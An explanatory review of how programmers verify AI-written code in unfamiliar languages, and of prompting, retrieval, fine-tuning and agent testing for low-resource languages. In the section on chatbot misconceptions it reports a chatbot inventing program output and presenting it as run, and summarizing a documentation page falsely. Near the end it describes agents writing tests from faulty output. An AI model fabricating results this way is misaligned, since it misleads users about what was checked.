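In about half of the accounts, people mention only one check. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, they mention only running the code. They may have checked more than they reported, since someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the output with what they expected. The researchers stress that they can't tell from their data whether people check too little.

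Respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the tool's output, from 1 to 5. This confidence had no reliable relationship with the kinds or number of checks they reported (the correlation with the number was 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (0.30). Some people may therefore feel sure of their judgment because they trust the tool, although unreported checks could hide a real relationship between checking and confidence.

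People reported similar checks regardless of how many years they had been programming. But an experienced programmer can still be new to a particular language. One respondent could have written the code in SAS, a statistics language, but had to use R because nobody else in the group used SAS. Everything took the respondent much longer in R.

### What each check requires

O'Brien had earlier interviewed 14 scientists for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025). Several had taken up a new language because their laboratory or collaborators used it. One geoscientist with 22 years of experience had moved from Fortran to MATLAB and then to Python, and still didn't find Python's use of different brackets intuitive. The geoscientist said they judged generated code by checking whether the function calls looked familiar, and by a feeling that the code "looks pretty much like what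 I would do".

Users who judge code by whether it looks familiar tend to miss a false carry-over, because the faulty line looks more familiar than the correct one. To a Python programmer reading Lua, `if n % 2 then` looks normal, while the correct `if n % 2 ~= 0 then` looks longer than necessary.

For *Grounded Copilot* (2022), Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, on tasks in Python, Rust, Haskell and Java. Programmers who already knew what they wanted to write judged suggestions quickly by looking for the keywords and control structures they expected. One trusted a suggestion more the closer it came to "the mental image I hold in my head". Programmers who were unsure how to proceed read more carefully, often line by line, and spent more time on documentation. Unfamiliarity can therefore make people more careful, but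 careful reading helps only if the reader applies the right rules.

Anyone can find a visible error by running the code. To notice a silent one, the user also has to know roughly what the answer should be, and scientists often write programs to find answers they don't know. One of O'Brien's interviewees, a psychology student, asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program ran, but it smoothed the data over twice the intended length, and the step meant to merge events that were close together merged none. The student accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until the interviewer asked. Both mistakes were silent, though neither involved a misunderstood language rule.

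A respondent in the 2025 survey had a better method, running the code on two small invented data files with obvious answers. This takes no knowledge of the language, since anyone can see that 1, 2, 3, 4 contains two odd numbers and that the Lua function returns 4.

People may run their code less often when they have an assistant. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study of JetBrains' coding tools in which programmers with AI assistance ran their code fewer times per hour. Some programmers also rely on the compiler to check their code. One of Barke's participants never ran their Rust program during a task designed to encourage testing, because a background tool reported type errors, but said they would have tested much more in Python. Someone who works the same way in Lua won't get those warnings, because standard Lua doesn't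 check types before the program runs.

Writing tests has a less obvious weakness. Suppose a Python programmer wants to test that the Lua function finds at least one odd number in a list:

```lua
assert(count_odd({1, 2}))
```

The equivalent test in Python would stop the program if the function returned 0. In Lua the test passes for any number, including 0, so it contains the same mistake as the function. Both rely on 0 counting as false, as it does in Python. Comparing the result with a specific number, as in `assert(count_odd({1, 2}) == 1)`, catches the faulty version, which returns 2.

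Checking the documentation would reveal the mistake, but people mostly look up what they don't recognize. Barke's participants checked unfamiliar functions and their arguments, such as the settings for a histogram. A Python programmer who sees `if` in an unfamiliar language has no obvious reason to look it up. Documentation can also be hard to use without some background. One of O'Brien's interviewees, who had learned to program on the job, used to close manuals because they had so many unknown words, and now asks ChatGPT to read them instead.

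Asking the model to explain its code also doesn't reliably reveal mistakes, because explanations make people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. One interviewee decided to use an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Some Copilot users compared several suggestions and assumed that a pattern was right if it was repeated. But if the model consistently applies Python's rule, every suggestion will contain the same mistake.

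### Checks that never happened

A user may also believe that the chatbot has already checked the code. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot in these conversations couldn't open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, so a request that assumed it could may have reflected a misconception.

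The researchers used language models to search 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, and reviewed the candidates themselves. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, they found 450 in which the user assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. The table shows the four most common kinds and how often the chatbot stated its limits in words such as "I cannot".

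| Assumed ability | Conversations | Chatbot stated a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 26% |
| Running code | 84 | 36% |
| Producing images, sound or other files | 62 | 63% |

In one conversation, a user asked for the result of some code, and the chatbot invented output and presented it as the result of running the code. In another, a user linked to a page of documentation and received "key points" that described a different method from the one on the page. A user who believes such replies has less reason to run the code or read the documentation.

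The 450 conversations don't show how common these beliefs are, because the automated search may have missed some and users may only have been testing the chatbot. Repeated requests are more informative. Among internet addresses used to ask the chatbot to read a web page, 18% were used to ask again in another conversation. No address used to request an image was used to request one again in another conversation. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users can see when an image is missing, but may never discover that a summary is invented. This resembles the difference between a visible error and a silent one. Alternatively, users who noticed a failure may have stopped using the service.

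Many newer chatbots can search the web and run code, so the same beliefs are now often correct. The user still has to know what the chatbot searched for or ran in a particular conversation. A chatbot with only a Python interpreter might test a Python version of the odd-number function, get the right answer and then give the user an untested Lua version.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

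Security research offers an older example of people accepting faults that they can't see by running a program, since insecure code often works normally until someone attacks it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave programming tasks to 47 people, most of them students. They randomly chose 33 who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, while the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of secure answers to the five tasks the researchers analyzed.

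| Task | Language | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those whose answers were insecure tended to trust it more. On the folder task, their average trust was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those whose answers were secure.

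In a study by Perry and colleagues, one participant who was very weak in JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did". People copied the assistant's output most often on the JavaScript task, which the researchers attribute partly to participants' unfamiliarity with the language.

The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the table suggests. After adjustment for security courses, student status and years of programming, the overall effect was just short of significance (p = 0.056). No single task showed a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. The paper is also inconsistent about the database task. In the text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code open to a common attack, but in the detailed results the figure for those without it is 21%. If 21% is correct, three people without the assistant made the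 mistake instead of one, and the difference would no longer be significant.

Later findings are mixed. *HiLDe* (2025) describes related studies as confirming Perry's result. But in a study of 25 participants, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, 2023) found that solutions written with Copilot were more secure for a harder problem and no different in security for an easier one. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment in C by Sandoval and colleagues in which the assistant led to only 10% more security bugs.

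In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code but gave limited help with security. Although the developers knew the researchers would evaluate security, only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot, and many didn't realize their final code was insecure.

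### When the reader and the model make the same mistake

A Python programmer who doesn't know Lua may be especially bad at catching mistakes in Lua code that come from Python. This is an inference from separate findings, and none of the studies described here tested the whole claim.

People tend to read familiar syntax in a new language by the rules they already know, as most of Tshukudu's students did when they compared arrays in Java. The problem is common enough that *It's Like Python But* (2018) presents a training tool to warn people learning R about it.

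Language models also sometimes follow familiar rules, as the tests with swapped operators and the Python-style `+` in TLA+ showed. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it is unclear how many of the silent errors in real Lua or R code come from applying another language's rules.

When a model wrongly applies Python's rule to another language, a reader who assumes the same rule will think the code is correct. Readers normally catch a mistake by noticing that the code does something they didn't intend, but here they believe it does what they intended.

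Suppose, for illustration, that 10 programs contain an ordinary logic error and 10 contain a false carry-over from Python. A Python programmer reads them all and catches 6 of the logic errors but none of the carry-overs. Carry-overs then make up 10 of the 14 remaining mistakes, or 71%, up from 50% before the review.

The effect should depend on which languages the reader knows. In MATLAB, `mean(1:n-1)` with `n` equal to 5 averages the numbers 1 to 4 and gives 2.5, because MATLAB subtracts before it applies the colon. R applies the colon first, so the same expression averages 0 to 4 and gives 2. A MATLAB user will probably read the R version the MATLAB way. A Python programmer is more likely to look it up, because the expression isn't valid Python. A Ruby programmer is more likely to catch the Lua mistake, since zero counts as true in Ruby too.

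An experiment to test the argument would have to compare how often people accept false carry-overs with how often they accept other kinds of mistakes. People evidently miss many of those too, since Kaufman and Murali's participants accepted about half of the incorrect assertions in Python, a language they could all read.

*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a suitable setup in which participants judge code suggestions for a fixed prompt and can't edit them. Researchers could write three versions of each Lua function: a correct one, one with a mistake carried over from Python, and one with an ordinary logic error, such as a loop that starts at the second item. Half of the participants would know Python but not Lua, and half would know both. They would accept or reject each function and predict its output for a short input list.

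If the argument is right, people who know only Python should accept the carry-overs much more often than the logic errors, and their predictions should match what Python would compute. The difference in acceptance should be much smaller among people who know Lua. If people who know only Python miss both equally often, the cause is more likely inattention or general difficulty reading Lua.

The model's part in these mistakes needs a separate test. Researchers could collect model-written Lua programs that run but give wrong results, and rewrite each one line by line in Python. If the Python version works, as it does for the odd-number function, the model probably carried over a Python rule that does not hold in Lua. Counting these cases would show how often this happens.

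### Reasons for doubt

*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2024) cites usage data in which developers accepted 29% of Copilot's suggestions in Python, 28% in JavaScript, 23% in TypeScript and 22% in all other languages. The lower rate in other languages may mean that developers are more careful there, or that the suggestions are worse. People also reject suggestions for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as having had something else in mind.

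Liang and colleagues also surveyed 410 developers in January 2023, mostly people interested enough in these tools to follow them on GitHub. Of those who had given up on generated code, 43% said they often did so because it didn't do what they intended. Respondents described several kinds of checks as frequent:

| Check | Developers who often use it |
|---|---|
| Quick visual inspection | 74% |
| Syntax checkers and similar tools | 71% |
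| Running the code | 69% |
| Examining the logic in detail | 64% |
| Consulting documentation | 38% |

These developers reported far more checking than the scientists did, but they were describing their general habits rather than a specific task. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) also found that developers tend to treat generated code as a draft to evaluate and modify.

People who know a language less well may even benefit more from an assistant. *Echoes of AI* (2025) summarizes a six-week experiment with about 100 participants at ANZ Bank. Those with an assistant finished Python tasks 42% faster on average, and the less proficient gained the most. But models are trained on a lot of Python, so the assistant probably made fewer mistakes than it would in Lua or Racket.

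Accepting code without a thorough check can also be reasonable. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty point out that looking at a plot may be all the checking that a change of color needs. In general, a check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the code is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the mistake, *L* is the cost of missing it and *C* is the cost of the check. Suppose the code is wrong 20% of the time and a missed mistake costs two hours. The other numbers here are invented too:

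| Check | Cost | Chance of finding the mistake | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading by someone who knows Lua | 10 minutes | 80% | 19 minutes |
| Careful reading by someone who knows only Python | 10 minutes | 20% | 5 minutes |
| Running a small example with a known answer | 2 minutes | 70% | 17 minutes |

With these numbers, the two-minute example is worth the time for someone who knows only Python, but spending ten minutes reading the code is not. If the result is going into a medical study, a missed mistake could do far more harm than two lost hours, so it would be worth finding someone who knows the language.

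## What documentation, examples, training and running the code change

A user who can't check a Lua function by reading it can try to get a better one from the model. Adding documentation or sample code to the prompt takes a few minutes. Training a model further takes data and expensive hardware, so only developers and some companies can do it. Running the code requires an interpreter and some way to recognize a wrong result, but only this step checks what the program does.

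### Documentation and examples in the prompt

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, compared five ways to improve models' code in R and Racket. The study's subtitle, "No Silver Bullet", sums up its main finding, which is that no method was best for every model and language. Three of the methods change only the prompt:

- **Translation rules** list Python's main constructs with their equivalents in R or Racket.
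- **Translation examples** show two Python functions, each with its R or Racket version.
- **Solved examples** show the same two R or Racket functions, with a description of each task in place of the Python code.

The other two methods train the model further. The table shows pass rates in percent on 161 HumanEval problems, with 50 attempts at each. DeepSeek Coder is an open model that comes in several sizes, and the table includes the versions with 1 billion and 33 billion parameters. The researchers couldn't fine-tune Copilot, which is a commercial product.

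| Model and language | No help | Translation rules | Translation examples | Solved examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1B, R | 13.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek 1B, Racket | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek 33B, R | 30.2 | 33.6 | 36.5 | 38.3 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek 33B, Racket | 32.5 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 36.2 | 28.0 |
| Copilot, R | 32.7 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 41.1 | |
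| Copilot, Racket | 24.3 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 25.7 | |

Examples raised the larger models' scores by up to 8 points, while the smallest model gained almost nothing from any of the prompts. Translation rules were the weakest method, lowering the score in 6 of 12 cases across all six models. Sample code also helped slightly more than explicit rules in the PyLang experiment.

Part of the benefit may come from showing the model what the tests expect. One task was to rescale a list of numbers to run from 0 to 1. Without help, DeepSeek 33B took the right approach but returned an R vector instead of the list the task asked for, and failed. When the prompt included the translation examples, which contained code that creates a list, the model returned a list. Many R programmers would find a vector more natural here, but the task asks for a list because it was translated from Python.

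In very new languages, examples help mainly with easy problems. In a 2026 study of Gleam and MoonBit by Giagnorio and colleagues, software found the five functions in public code most similar to each request and added them to the prompt. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval in Gleam rose from 7.6% to 15.5%. On the hard problems, its score rose from 0.9% to 8.1% in MoonBit, but only from 1.0% to 1.2% in Gleam.

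Adding the sentence "In Lua, only `false` and `nil` count as false" to the prompt would probably be enough to get a correct odd-number function. But a user who knows to add that sentence also knows what to check in the answer.

### Retrieval and tool calls

With retrieval, software chooses the documentation, so the user doesn't have to. In the study of Gleam and MoonBit, it worked in four steps:

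1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, writes a plan for the task that doesn't depend on any programming language.
2. It turns each step of the plan into a question, such as "How to sort a list?"
3. A search finds the five most relevant passages in the documentation for each question, and GPT-4o mini summarizes them.
4. The questions and summaries go into the prompt for the model that writes the code.

Retrieving documentation reduced syntax errors by 9%, while the five examples reduced them by 15%. Examples also led to higher pass rates than retrieval in 15 of 24 comparisons, not far from an even split. On the hard Gleam problems, GPT-4o did slightly better with retrieved documentation (2.2%) than with examples (1.2%).

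This kind of retrieval is particularly weak at catching false carry-overs. A plan for the odd-number function would include a step such as "check whether the number is odd". The resulting question would probably lead to the passage on the percent sign, which works in Lua as a Python programmer expects. The useful passage is on conditions, but no step in the plan would prompt a search for whether 0 counts as false.

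A tool call lets the model get information or take actions while it works. The model writes a request, such as a search term or a command to run a file, in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is continuing.

*Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025), from Microsoft, compared tool calling with retrieval, agent-style workflows and generation guided by feedback. Tool calling was especially effective in low-resource languages. High-resource languages benefited more from retrieval and agent workflows, which the paper attributes to the models' greater familiarity with those languages. A tool also has less to correct when a model already writes good Python.

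How much a tool helps with silent errors depends on what it checks. `if n % 2 then` passes a syntax check, and running the function helps only if the model has the right count to compare with the result.

### Training on translated code

Further training needs many correct programs, which are exactly what a less-documented language lacks. Cassano and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with MultiPL-T, a method that makes training data out of Python code:

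1. Start with Python functions that have good descriptions.
2. Have StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, write tests for each function, and discard the invalid ones.
3. Translate the tests into the target language with conventional compilers, which follow fixed rules.
4. Have StarCoder translate the function itself, and keep the translation only if it passes the translated tests.
5. Fine-tune a model on the functions that remain.

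From 133,168 Python functions, this produced 37,592 in R and 40,489 in Racket, or 28% and 30% of the original number.

The method can filter out false carry-overs because the expected results come from the Python side. If a Python test checks that 1, 2, 3, 4 contains two odd numbers, the Lua test checks the same. A translation with `if n % 2 then` returns 4, so it fails the test and is left out of the training data.

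Using tests to filter translated training examples works only if the tests include an input that exposes the error. Cassano and colleagues kept functions whose tests had high statement coverage, meaning that the tests run most of the lines. But a single test on the list 1, 3, 5 would run every line of the Python odd-number function, and the faulty Lua version would still pass. It would then become a training example of the mistake the method is meant to remove.

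The fine-tuning results in the table above come from this data. DeepSeek 1B improved from 7.0% to 18.1% in Racket, while DeepSeek 33B fell from 32.5% to 28.0%. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest the data was too limited to update such a large model properly. The larger model may instead have got worse by imitating StarCoder, an older model less than half its size. The true drop may be larger, because the researchers chose the best of three training stages by its score on the test problems, which favors fine-tuning.

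### Training on the little code that exists

Gleam and MoonBit have so little public code that Giagnorio and colleagues used nearly all they could find. They collected 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit, including the official documentation, and continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on each language. Training of this kind can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so they used the base version, which hadn't yet learned to follow them. They then added that ability back by arithmetic. For each of the model's internal numbers,

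new value = value after further training + (instruction version − base version)

If a number is 0.50 in the base version, 0.53 in the published instruction-following version and 0.46 after training on MoonBit, the new value is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. This takes very little computing power. The pass rates on the hard problems rose at both stages:

| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
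| Published instruction-following version | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Base version after further pretraining | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| With instruction-following added back | 26.1% | 32.6% |

These gains are far larger than those from examples or retrieval. But some programs still fail, and the study's counts of syntax errors can be used to estimate what happened to them. The next table covers all three collections of MoonBit problems, assuming that the counts include all ten attempts at each of the 736 problems. For the published version, the split between syntax errors and other failures is based on the finding that at least about two-thirds of failures were syntax errors.

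| Version, writing MoonBit | Pass | Do not parse | Parse but fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | 11% | 59% or more | 30% or less |
| After further pretraining | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| With instruction-following added back | 46% | 2% | 51% |

As with PyLang, training produced both more correct programs and more well-formed but incorrect ones. Some of the incorrect programs crash or fail MoonBit's type check, so not all of the errors are silent. A user of the trained model would see far fewer syntax errors, but about half of the programs would be wrong for some other reason.

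Some training methods reward correct output directly, so they penalize silent errors as much as visible ones. Agnostics, a method from Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, improved models of up to 8 billion parameters in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, and reduced fundamental mistakes about the languages. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) trains a model of the same size in two stages, using compiler messages to teach syntax and then tests of the output to teach problem-solving. Documentation can also provide training data. In *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages*, a strong model used Excel formula documentation to write textbook-style examples. Training smaller models on these examples had advantages over ordinary retrieval.

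### Training on the same program in several languages

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Parallel-SFT* that training a model in one programming language, such as Python, often fails to improve its code in others. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one language at a time with reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that pass tests. The model's code in that language improved, but its code in Go, PHP and Ruby improved little when the training was in a different language, and sometimes got worse.

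The researchers suspected that the model lacked examples of equivalent programs. The same news story may appear in many human languages, but a program written in Python seldom has a published Ruby version. They therefore added a fine-tuning stage before the reinforcement learning. A larger model translated Python solutions into other languages, with 57% of its translations passing the tests, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then compared three sets of training data, each with about 142,000 programs for the same 3,111 problems:

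| Training set | Languages | Languages in which each problem appears |
|---|---|---|
| Single language | 1 | 1 |
| Non-parallel | 8 | 1 |
| Parallel | 8 | 8 |

The non-parallel set is the important control because it covers as many languages as the parallel set but has no problem solved in more than one. Training on several languages sometimes helped on its own, but the parallel set gave the best transfer to Go, PHP and Ruby, which were not in the training set. For languages that were in the training set, reinforcement learning in Python worked better than training directly in the language being tested.

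Wu and colleagues also found that the model's internal representations of equivalent programs became more similar, even in languages outside the training set. That could reduce errors carried over from one language to another. For example, the Python line `if n % 2:` is equivalent to the Lua line `if n % 2 ~= 0 then`, but it looks more like `if n % 2 then`, which behaves differently in Lua. However, the study measured overall performance and didn't count such errors. It also used only one small model, and Go, PHP and Ruby have much more public code than Racket or Gleam.

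### Six agents in four eccentric languages

Running the code lets a model correct mistakes that its training and prompt did not prevent. Sharma and colleagues tested this with six coding agents in four languages from *EsoLang-Bench*.

Each agent worked through 80 problems in order. It could edit files, keep them for later problems and run programs as often as it liked, but it had to make up its own test inputs. When it was ready, it submitted a program to six hidden tests. It could see how many tests the program passed, but not the inputs or the expected outputs, and it had three submissions per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

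| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

The best and worst of the six agents scored 88.4 points apart. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from popular Python projects, the same agents scored within 6.6 points of each other. Chance had little effect, because no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems over three complete runs.

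The low scores from prompting alone clearly underestimated what GPT-5.4 could do with tools. It solved almost all of the problems as an agent, after solving at most about 11% of the same problems in any of these languages with prompting. Running code wasn't the only difference, since the agent also used a very high reasoning setting and had a reference card with common patterns and pitfalls. Its scores as an agent left almost no room for later models to improve on these problems.

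### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. A Brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, using `>` and `<` to move along the row and `+` and `-` to change the current cell. The programmer has to remember which cell holds what and where the program currently is. A Python program can keep track of this instead, as in this small constructed example:

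```python
position = 0

def move_to(cell):
    global position
    step = ">" if cell > position else "<"
    code = step * abs(cell - position)
    position = cell
    return code

TOTAL = 2
print(move_to(TOTAL) + "+" * 3)
```

It prints `>>+++`, Brainfuck code that moves to the cell for the total and adds 3. The agents built much larger generators of this kind, with functions for arithmetic, comparisons and printing numbers.

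Opus 4.6 turned to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which was to add two whole numbers. A Brainfuck cell holds only values from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0, so adding 200 and 100 in one cell gives 44. The agent's first program was 1,884 characters long and failed the hidden tests. The agent then wrote a Python generator that stored numbers digit by digit along with their sign. This generator produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program that passed all six tests, and the agent reused it on later problems. The main account describes the failed program as handwritten, but in a transcript in the appendix, a simpler generator produced the first failure. The agent says in the transcript that large and negative numbers caused it.

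The generators didn't have to be written in Python. Opus 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems with Python generators, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, and GPT-5.4 solved between 77 and 79 with each. Both agents solved far fewer when Sharma and colleagues banned generators. The ban also removed the agents' access to the shell, which they normally used to run their code, so it may have made testing harder too. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems by writing Brainfuck directly, compared with 6% in the earlier prompting experiment with interpreter feedback.

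The ban hardly affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare. Sharma and colleagues explain in their online summary that the agents could already solve those problems without a generator. This is puzzling for Whitespace, because the paper's appendix reports that Opus 4.6 built a generator before its first Whitespace problem.

Weaker agents gained little from advice to write generators, but two of the three did far better in Brainfuck when they also received helper code. The results in Befunge-98 were similar, in problems solved out of 80:

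| Agent | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The helper code for Befunge-98 was a small simulator for testing programs. The agents could already run programs through the benchmark's own interpreter, so GPT-5.4 mini apparently gained a great deal from a more convenient way to test.

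More test runs don't help every agent. The researchers allowed agents 3, 5, 15, 30 or unlimited test runs per problem. Opus 4.6 did better with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 solved very few problems however many runs it had.

Agents also fall back on Python when asked to use more ordinary languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, a study of five recent models in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, found that agents often wrote a first version in Python when the requested language was unfamiliar. They also repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile, and favored their own test inputs over the tests they were given.

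### What tests can miss

The agents' success in Brainfuck is weak evidence that they would avoid false carry-overs in Lua. Brainfuck looks so unlike Python that it has little familiar syntax to misread. Using a Python program to generate the Lua doesn't remove the risk, because the program can still output `if n % 2 then`. The agents also learned from hidden tests when a program was wrong, while a user who asks for a Lua function usually has no such tests.

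An agent that writes its own tests may not catch the mistake. Here are five tests it could write for the odd-number function:

| Test in Lua | Correct function | Faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| `assert(count_odd({1, 3, 5}) == 3)` | Passes | Passes |
| `assert(count_odd({1, 2, 3, 4}) == 2)` | Passes | Fails |
| `assert(count_odd({1, 2}))` | Passes | Passes |
| `assert(not count_odd({2, 4}))` | Fails | Fails |
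| `assert(count_odd({1, 2, 3, 4}) == 4)` | Fails | Passes |

The second test is the only one that the correct function passes and the faulty function fails. The third and fourth rest on the same false assumption as the faulty function. The fourth is especially troublesome because the correct function fails it, which could lead an agent to "repair" working code. An agent could produce the fifth test by running the faulty function and recording its output as the expected result.

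Writing a first version in Python can get around this. If an agent runs a Python version and a Lua version on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and gets 2 from Python and 4 from Lua, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. The comparison is particularly useful for catching logic wrongly carried over from Python, because that logic works correctly in the Python version. It doesn't reveal a mistake that both versions share, such as skipping the first item.

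The comparison also needs inputs on which the two languages differ. A list of three random whole numbers fails to expose the Lua mistake only if all three are odd, which happens about one time in eight, so ten such lists would almost certainly expose it. But the OCaml condition `n mod 2 = 1` goes wrong only for negative odd numbers, so testing with positive numbers would never expose it.

A user who has only the Lua function and doesn't know the right count can still test the function by changing the list and comparing the results. Adding a 2 shouldn't change how many odd numbers the list contains, but it raises the faulty function's answer by one. This test works even on a list of 10,000 measurements whose odd numbers nobody has counted.

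Some users can't run the code. A Lua script for a game may work only inside the game engine, and a company's private language may run only on the company's own systems. These users can ask the model to write every condition as an explicit comparison, such as `n % 2 ~= 0`, so the code doesn't depend on whether 0 counts as false. But they have to know that conditions are a risk, and the request doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as misusing a negative index in R.
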